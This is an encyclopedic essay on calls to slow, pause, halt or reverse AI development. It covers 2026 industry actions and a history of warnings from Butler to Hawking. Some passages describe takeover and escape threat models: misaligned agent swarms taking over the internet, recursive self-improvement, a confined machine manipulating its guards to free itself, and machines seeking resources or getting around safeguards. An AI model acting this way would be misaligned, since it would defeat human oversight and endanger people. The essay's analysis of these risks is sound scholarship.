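# Calls to Halt or Reverse AI Development: The Scientists' Warnings and Whether It Could Be Done

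## What a slowdown, a pause, a halt and a reversal of AI would each mean

Calls to halt or reverse AI development are demands that companies and governments stop building more capable AI, or undo some of what they have already built. Most stem from fears that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves and that someone will use such machines to do great harm. The worry is older than the electronic computer, but the physicist Stephen Hawking brought it to a wide audience between 2014 and 2018. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which compete to build the most capable AI, said that their industry should slow down.

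It was not obvious exactly what the three executives were asking for. A Reuters explainer, Geo News' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), described them as calling for a pause. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that had prompted the other two, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for a slower rate of improvement and wrote that his proposal "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that nobody had substantively explained the word "slowdown". To say what a given demand would stop, one has to know how a model is made and how it reaches its users.

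### From chip to user

The model behind a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is, in effect, a very large mathematical formula. It turns text or images into numbers, performs a long series of calculations on them and produces a reply. The numbers inside the formula are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

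Developers train and run large models on specialized chips, installed by the thousand in data centers. In December 2025, Amodei said that AI companies must decide years ahead how much computing capacity they will need, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. He added that the chips keep working for many years, although they lose value as better ones reach the market. A ban on new models would therefore leave a large stock of working chips, and someone would have to know what their owners were doing with them.

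Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Later stages make the model useful. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers also use these stages for much of their work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

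A model's compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, treats total training compute as a key factor in what a model can do. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 3,000 years on a single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, and about four months on 10,000 such chips working together. Many proposals for stopping AI focus first on chips because a project of that size is difficult to hide.

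A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Before release, its developer tests it and often uses it internally to write code and help with research on the next model. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry. People worry most that AI development will lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

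A finished model reaches users in one of two ways. With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests to them. Some users do this through an app. Others use another company's product, which passes their requests along through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic earned most of its 2025 revenue this way, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The developer can change a hosted model or switch it off for everyone at once.

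An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Once people have downloaded it, the developer doesn't know where all the copies are and can't switch them off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as the reason for postponing an open-weight release in July 2025. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report, quotes him as writing that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out.

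### Four kinds of stop

The words slowdown, pause, halt and reversal each name an intervention at a different point in this process.

| Term | Meaning | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Development continues at a deliberately reduced pace | The pace |
| Pause | Some kind of AI development stops for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met | The next training run |
| Halt | Some kind of AI development stops, with no date for resuming | All further training runs of that kind |
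| Reversal | Someone withdraws AI that already exists or is in use, so that less capable AI is available than before | The copies already in use |

The simplest slowdown would be a speed limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. Anthropic adopted a narrower limit on November 30, 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*; Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Without a wait, a new model can start work on its successor at once, the successor can do the same, and each generation may arrive sooner than the last. A two-week wait matters little if a generation takes six months, but it would matter a great deal if AI had cut that to three weeks.

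OpenAI's decision of August 2026 shows that a pause can end after a fixed time or when a condition is met. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. The Tribune's headline was *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, while Heath's (2026) was *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Both descriptions are fair, because stopping one kind of training slowed the company as a whole.

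A pause has to specify what work must stop and when it can resume. The best-known request for one, an open letter of March 2023, asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to a 2026 report in Inc. Russia, Altman objected at the time that the letter lacked technical nuance and did not explain where a pause was needed.

The clearest example of a proposed halt is a draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that governments stop dangerous advances in AI capability while people keep the AI applications that are already safe. Under the treaty, governments would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, track AI chips and verify their use, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. The institute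 wants the agreement to last until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. That condition makes the proposal similar to a pause, but it has no date for resuming, and its backers would accept a very long wait.

Reversals are rarer, but one example came on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every user and left its other models running (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The AI that the public could get from Anthropic was then less capable than it had been the day before. In a statement quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".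 It could comply within hours because the models were hosted, and it still held the weights, so it could restore the service once the government relented. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the order.

None of the four implies the others. Under a halt on training, people could keep using the current ChatGPT. A reversal alone would take a model away from its users but leave the developer free to train a better one. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, raised another possibility in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the newest models but do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside the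 companies.

### Is it dangerous, should we stop, and could we?

Arguments about stopping AI tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the danger is real, whether stopping is desirable, and whether it is possible. The first depends on what future systems will be able to do and what they will try to do. The second also depends on what people would lose by going without more capable AI, and on who would gain from their restraint. The third depends on chips, inspectors, companies and governments.

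Amodei wants AI development to slow down. He has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely.

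The worry about authoritarian states would disappear if those states stopped too, but the other two reasons would remain even if everyone complied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. That question is useful for anyone who rejects a pause by pointing to China, because if they answer yes, the remaining dispute is about diplomacy and verification.

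OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) committed the company to operating as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans) were existential, but held that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. By November 30, 2026, OpenAI had attached a condition, stating in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

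The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that AI development is dangerous and that halting it is desirable. It believes its proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into force now, but concedes that the political will does not exist. An expert CNA consulted for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

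The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that President Donald Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and added that "whoever wins with AI wins". Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still agree with the second remark if they fear a Chinese lead more. The article also gives estimates of the danger from two insiders. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because Williams's depends on an assumption about what those measures could achieve.

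People can also distrust those who give the warnings and still want restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that an unrestrained race for customers and investment invites the worst outcomes. Karpf objected to letting Amodei, whose company was winning that race, set the pace for everyone.

### From 1863 to December 2026

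- 1863: The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper letter predicting that machines would come to rule over people.
- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.
- 2014: Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
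- November 30, 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a date that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* marked four years later.
- March 2023: The open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared.
- July 28, 2026: More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development, as ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) reported.
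- September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed. At the end of the month Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.
- November 30, 2026: Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

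By then AI had become an everyday tool. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of December 3, 2026. The company had reported 900 million weekly users in February. Google counted a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August, and Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. Weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish report. The counts also can't be added together, because many people use more than one service.

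## Warnings before Hawking, from 1863 to 2000

Few of the people who warned about intelligent machines before Hawking wanted anyone to stop building them. The novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country that had stopped, and in 2000 the software engineer Bill Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research. In the years between, Alan Turing expected machines to take control but proposed no response, Norbert Wiener asked for foresight, I. J. Good wanted an intelligent machine built soon, and Vernor Vinge thought a ban was bound to fail. Butler's letter, the earliest of these warnings, also claimed that it was already too late to stop.

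### Butler and the country without machines

Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on June 13, 1863. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its argument to machinery. He wrote that machines descend from simpler machines, that their usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals, and that they change much faster than animals do. He argued that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. People would then be "the inferior race".

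Butler expected the machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, probably in more comfort than before. He did not expect them to kill anyone, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he noted that factories already used machinery to make machinery.

In the last few lines, Butler proposed a remedy, "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, without exception. He added that anyone who called this impossible would prove that the harm was already done and that people were already slaves. This argument treats every practical objection as evidence in its favor. It is also wrong as it stands, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as a city depends on its sewers. But Butler was right that a machine becomes harder to remove as people come to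 rely on it.

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that carried out the program. Centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor there wrote a book arguing that machines would supplant humanity. The professor took no reassurance from how little consciousness machines had, since a mollusc has little either, and machines had advanced further in a thousand years than animals had in millions. The professor feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any existing machine, but still wanted the most advanced ones destroyed. The Erewhonians agreed. They reversed development by scrapping every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years, and halted it by making further invention a crime.

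In Butler's *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians banned machines less than 271 years old, a cutoff they reached by haggling, much of it over a mangle that washerwomen used. A civil war over the machines is said to have halved the population. The anti-machine party fought it with every known improvement in weaponry and invented several more. After winning, they burned the engineering treatises and wrecked the workshops. Antiquarians later dug up the fragments and worked out what each machine had done and how to make it, but the ban held because by then nobody wanted the machines back.

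Butler did not want machines destroyed. In the preface to the novel's second edition, he denied that he was mocking Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He had also written a second newspaper article about machines, which he worked into the novel as a reply to the professor. In the reply, machines are extra limbs of the human body, and destroying them would be self-mutilation. Later scientists took the prediction about machines seriously but mostly ignored the proposal to destroy them.

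### Turing's forecast and the quarrel between Wiener and Samuel

Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, was among those readers. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion program made in Manchester. Most of the talk argues that a machine could learn from experience and come to imitate a human mind closely. In the last few sentences, Turing warned that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

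Turing proposed no remedy. He foresaw opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In another BBC talk that year, he said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already considered stopping and rejected it. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage from his book *Cybernetics* (1948) in which he wrote that the field's founders stood in a moral position that was "not very comfortable". He argued that they could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying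 would only leave the subject to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. This is an early form of the argument that careful people must build a dangerous technology because careless people otherwise will. Wiener did not always apply it to himself. In 1947 he had publicly refused to give a missile engineer a copy of one of his wartime papers.

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, explained how people could lose control of machines less intelligent than themselves. Speed alone might be enough, because people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, just as a clever driver who reacts too slowly still hits the wall. Learning makes the problem worse. Wiener's main example was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy after reviewing past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours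 of play.

Wiener also warned that a machine could be given the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, because the two do not go together, as slaveholders had found.

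Wiener's remedy was for human understanding of machines to advance in step with their performance. He called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better. Taken literally, his remedy would require a slowdown whenever understanding fell behind, but he asked for imagination and foresight and never proposed a limit on research. In a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers might get the upper hand and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

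Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down.

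*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported the rest of Samuel's case. Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and even instruct one machine to design a more powerful one. But people would first have to show the machine how, which would require an even greater understanding of their own, so they would stay ahead. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. Researchers were already building small devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, but Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

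Samuel turned out to be wrong on this point. The weights of today's models work as adjustable connections of that kind, and developers can train them without understanding what each one does. Developers did not have to copy the brain cell by cell or find a full theory of intelligence first. Samuel's own program had already shown on a small scale that a programmer can write a learning procedure and then lose to the program that uses it.

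His refutation also missed Wiener's main point, which did not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner told it to, but the owner is ruined because nobody intervened in time.

Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) granted that computers had outgrown the limits that once reassured Wiener, but called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and close to paranoid. That was a fair judgment of the machines of 1981, which had done a great deal of good and had not taken control of anything.

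In the 1960s, most of the public worried about unemployment. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Hong also describes the historian Lewis Mumford, who wrote in 1964 that people should cut the whole technological system back until it left room for human choices. Mumford was criticizing industrial society and its bureaucracies more than thinking machines.

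### Good's docile machine and Vinge's race

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied the idea that later warnings rest on. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it could leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

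Good's argument depends heavily on that condition, but he did little to support it. If people need the machine to tell them how to control it, they must switch it on before they know how, and then trust the advice of the system they are worried about. Good nevertheless opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the end of the century.

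Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, initially wanted to hurry it, but late in life he came to think it dangerous and unstoppable. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he did not ask for a halt either then or earlier.

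In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He allowed that it might never happen, for example if computer hardware stopped improving. But he argued that if it could happen, competition would make it happen, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that outlawing such advances merely ensures that "someone else will get them first".

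Vinge thought the alternatives to a ban were weak too. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards could spend years of its own time devising helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous ones. He hoped instead to shape how the change began, especially through computers that would extend human intelligence rather than replace it.

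Vinge's case against a ban is strong when one country or company acts alone, but much weaker when everyone joins, because it depends on "someone else" outside the ban getting there first. He asserted that even universal fear would not be enough to stop development, but his explanation concerns what happens when some people abstain and others don't. To show that a universal ban would fail, he needed to show that cheaters could do the work undetected or that nobody could make them stop. That was easy to assume in 1993, when nobody knew what equipment a superhuman machine would need.

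### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was the first prominent technologist to call for a stop and try to explain how it might work. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Joy had assumed that such machines were far off, but he had come to believe that molecular electronics would keep computers improving until about 2030. By then they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means doubling in power every 18 months.

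Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machine intelligence. He compared them with the weapons of the twentieth century. A government needs rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities to build a nuclear bomb. He thought the newer technologies would need none of these, so individuals or small groups could use them with knowledge alone. Their products might also copy themselves. While a bomb explodes only once, an engineered germ or a self-replicating microscopic machine can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it.

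Joy also warned that intelligent robots could be dangerous even if nobody meant harm. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. He also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book that he had found persuasive before he saw that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured one of Joy's friends. Kaczynski suggested that people might never deliberately hand power to machines, but might drift into such dependence on them that turning them off would amount to suicide. Butler had made a similar point in 1863, though jokingly. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought this reasoning had to be answered on its merits.

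He considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. He thought people could not settle space soon enough to escape, and that a shield against runaway nanotechnology would have to be so powerful that it might itself attack the living world. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This halt would apply to research as well as to products.

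The history of the atomic bomb convinced Joy that people have to decide whether to stop a large project before it acquires a momentum of its own. Many of the physicists on the Manhattan Project had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but the work went on after Germany surrendered. As evidence that people can stop, Joy pointed to biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. American officials had realized that such weapons were hard to invent but would be easy for others to copy, so the country was safer if nobody developed them.

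Joy knew that inspection would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave traces, and governments could separate military from civilian uses reasonably well, whereas genetics and computing were commercial from the start. He wanted a verification system modeled on the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and admitted that it would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy wrote that he could imagine becoming morally obliged to stop his own work on software.

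Joy never said which research his proposal would end. He hoped people would first agree on where they wanted to go and then understand what to give up. This is a serious omission for robotics, because the same faster chips and better programs can be used in a hospital or in a would-be superhuman machine, and a rule needs a clear line between the two. His best precedent was also weaker than he suggested, since the convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons program after signing it.

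Joy also wrongly thought that people would need only knowledge to build dangerous machines. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which helps his case because it makes the work more like the nuclear industry than like that of the lone hobbyist he feared. His description better fits the use of open-weight models that someone else has already trained.

### The replies to Joy

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting technologies forward in a straight line and leaving out the governments, markets, courts and protesters that redirect them. Genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable until public resistance checked it. Self-replicating nanotechnology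 barely existed outside the imagination, and robots, they thought, lacked the social abilities to organize and improve themselves as people do.

Brown and Duguid's point about nanotechnology has held up well, since no one has built the free-living replicators that Joy feared. Their point about machines has not, because computers can now converse, write programs and help design their successors, and Brown and Duguid gave no reason to expect this so soon. Their best argument, that society shapes technology, is not an objection to relinquishment. If protesters and regulators could check genetically modified crops, people can stop a profitable technology, and Joy's essay was an attempt to start that kind of resistance. Brown and Duguid's argument does count against Vinge, who held that competition would defeat any law or custom.

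Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) and at greater length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted that the dangers were real, and he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that nobody should build machines able to replicate themselves in the natural environment. But he opposed giving up whole fields. He argued that this would deprive sick and poor people of the benefits, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, because the dangerous capabilities come from thousands of small, useful advances. He also argued that it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

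Distinguishing broad bans from narrow ones is a real improvement on Joy, who had blurred the difference. The claim about totalitarianism depends on how broad the ban is and what the work requires. To stop every laboratory in the world from studying genes, a government would need to watch an enormous number of people, far more than to stop a project that fills a building with scarce chips. A ban would also drive work underground more easily if the work needed only a test tube than if it needed computers that use a power station's output.

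Kurzweil also offered computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves, and nothing like them had existed a few decades earlier, yet programmers had built defenses that kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computing. He answered the objection that viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that this was why people released them so casually and defended against them so slowly, and that people would take more care with lives at stake. They might, but antivirus software improved because programmers survived each attack and repaired what it had broken. That method works only if early failures are survivable, and whether they would be is in dispute for a machine that can outthink the people repairing it.

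On artificial intelligence, Kurzweil largely conceded the point. In the 2005 book he wrote that no purely technical safeguard would work against a greater intelligence, because it would always find a way around measures that a lesser one had devised. He could only recommend that people promote good values in their own society, hoping that the machines growing out of it would share them. He had given good reasons not to abandon genetics or nanotechnology wholesale, but for the machines that Butler, Turing and Good had written about, his answer was close to Good's condition that the machine be docile.

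## What Stephen Hawking said about AI, and what he asked for

Stephen Hawking warned about AI from 2001 until 2017, but he did not ask for a halt to AI research in any of his main public statements. He most often asked for more work on keeping AI under control. He also backed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, and in 2017 he suggested that everyone might "stop for a moment", though this was a milder proposal than it sounds.

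Hawking was a Cambridge cosmologist, known for his work on black holes and for the bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. He had motor neuron disease and spoke through a computer.

### The 2001 interview that newspapers got wrong

In September 2001, the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super race was more likely to succeed humanity. In *Hawking*, Carrell (2001) reported in The Independent that Hawking wanted people to use genetic engineering to stay ahead of computers. Carrell also mentioned wiring computers to the brain as an alternative. IT World Canada also reported both remedies.

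Ray Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original English answer, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become about 4,000 times as powerful while one altered generation grew up. He said it was urgent to connect brains directly to computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. Angelica blamed the error on translation into German and back. Hawking gave the Daily Telegraph the same answer a month later, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001).

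In 2001, Hawking wanted to improve people and leave the machines alone, much as Vinge had in 1993. He did not explain why faster hardware would become intelligent. It is also unclear what people would contribute to a partnership with machines once the machines were thousands of times faster.

### The article and the interview of 2014

Hawking wrote about AI again in May 2014, when *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. The headline of his article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, gave only his name, but he wrote it with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

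The four scientists argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and that Good's intelligence explosion was therefore possible. They thought AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could. They also expected huge benefits, perhaps including an end to war, disease and poverty.

Hawking and his co-authors complained that hardly anyone was preparing. If a superior alien civilization announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on. Yet they could find little serious research on the risks of AI outside a few non-profit institutes. They asked readers to consider what could be done now to improve the odds, but proposed no limit on AI research. The comparison makes that omission easy to miss, because aliens would come whatever people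 did, whereas AI will arrive only if people build it.

Hawking's famous warning about AI appeared on December 2, 2014, in BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He gave the interview to present a new communication system from Intel. The British company SwiftKey had supplied software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The interviewer explained in BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that the question about AI came up because of SwiftKey's work.

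Hawking said the primitive AI of the time had already proved very useful. He feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because he thought it would redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. His warning was about a machine that did not exist, and he did not say what anyone should do about it.

He did offer a remedy that week in another newspaper, calling for self-sustaining colonies in space in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He also repeated his 2001 comparison between 18 years and 18 months. He was worried about several dangers, including nuclear war and engineered viruses, and thought a disaster on Earth was nearly certain within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. A colony might well survive a plague on Earth, but it would be a much poorer defense against a machine that could out-invent its makers, because such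 a machine could presumably build rockets to reach it.

### The one ban he supported

In January 2015, Hawking signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. He signed a second letter that July, this one asking for a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter, reproduced by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human chooses.

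The signatories thought autonomous weapons were years away, not decades. They warned that because the weapons would need no rare or costly materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon get them too. The letter proposed banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By the organizers' count, 20,171 people signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. They included Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

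The ban would halt only one military use of AI. The signatories presented it as a way to protect the rest of the field, because AI weapons might provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. They thought the ban was urgent because the weapons would be cheap and need no special materials, but this would also make them easy to build in secret and the ban hard to enforce. Hawking raised another difficulty in 2017, when he asked how a ban would define autonomy precisely.

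### Ants, snails and the line he did not draw

Hawking explained his fears most fully in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted them. A teacher of AI complained that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that this was a misrepresentation and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone who has nothing against ants but builds a hydroelectric dam and drowns the ants in the valley. A superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs.

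A biologist objected that living things compete because evolution selected them for reproduction, and that the same need not be true of a machine. Hawking accepted the point about evolution and agreed that a designed machine could have any goal, but he wrote that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine survives and has more resources. He credited this argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It is clearly better than the argument in his BBC interview, where he had described people and machines as rival species, with people evolving more slowly.

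Another user asked how much intelligence AI could safely have. Hawking put the line where AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. Beyond it, he said, machines might exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed that of snails. He did not add that nobody should cross the line. He told a different questioner that developers should aim for "beneficial intelligence" rather than undirected intelligence. Since it might take decades to learn how, he wanted the research to start immediately and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

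He also worried about who would own the machines. If the machines produced everything people needed, everyone could live in leisure, or most people could be miserably poor if the owners lobbied successfully against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend was toward the second outcome. Research on controlling AI would not prevent that, because the machines would be doing what their owners wanted.

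By October 2016 some of the research Hawking had asked for had funding. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reports that he spoke at the opening of a £10 million center that four universities had set up to study the future of intelligence. In the speech (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*), he recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and he was glad that "someone was listening". He also said that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with humanity's. This was vaguer than his account on Reddit, where he had said that a badly chosen goal was enough to make AI dangerous.

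### "Perhaps we should all stop for a moment"

Hawking's proposals became more political in 2017. In March he told The Times that human aggression, combined with modern technology, might destroy humanity. Abramson (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* that he mused about a world government that could deal with this danger and with threats such as AI. Such a government could presumably enforce a halt to AI development, but his remark, as reported, did not mention one.

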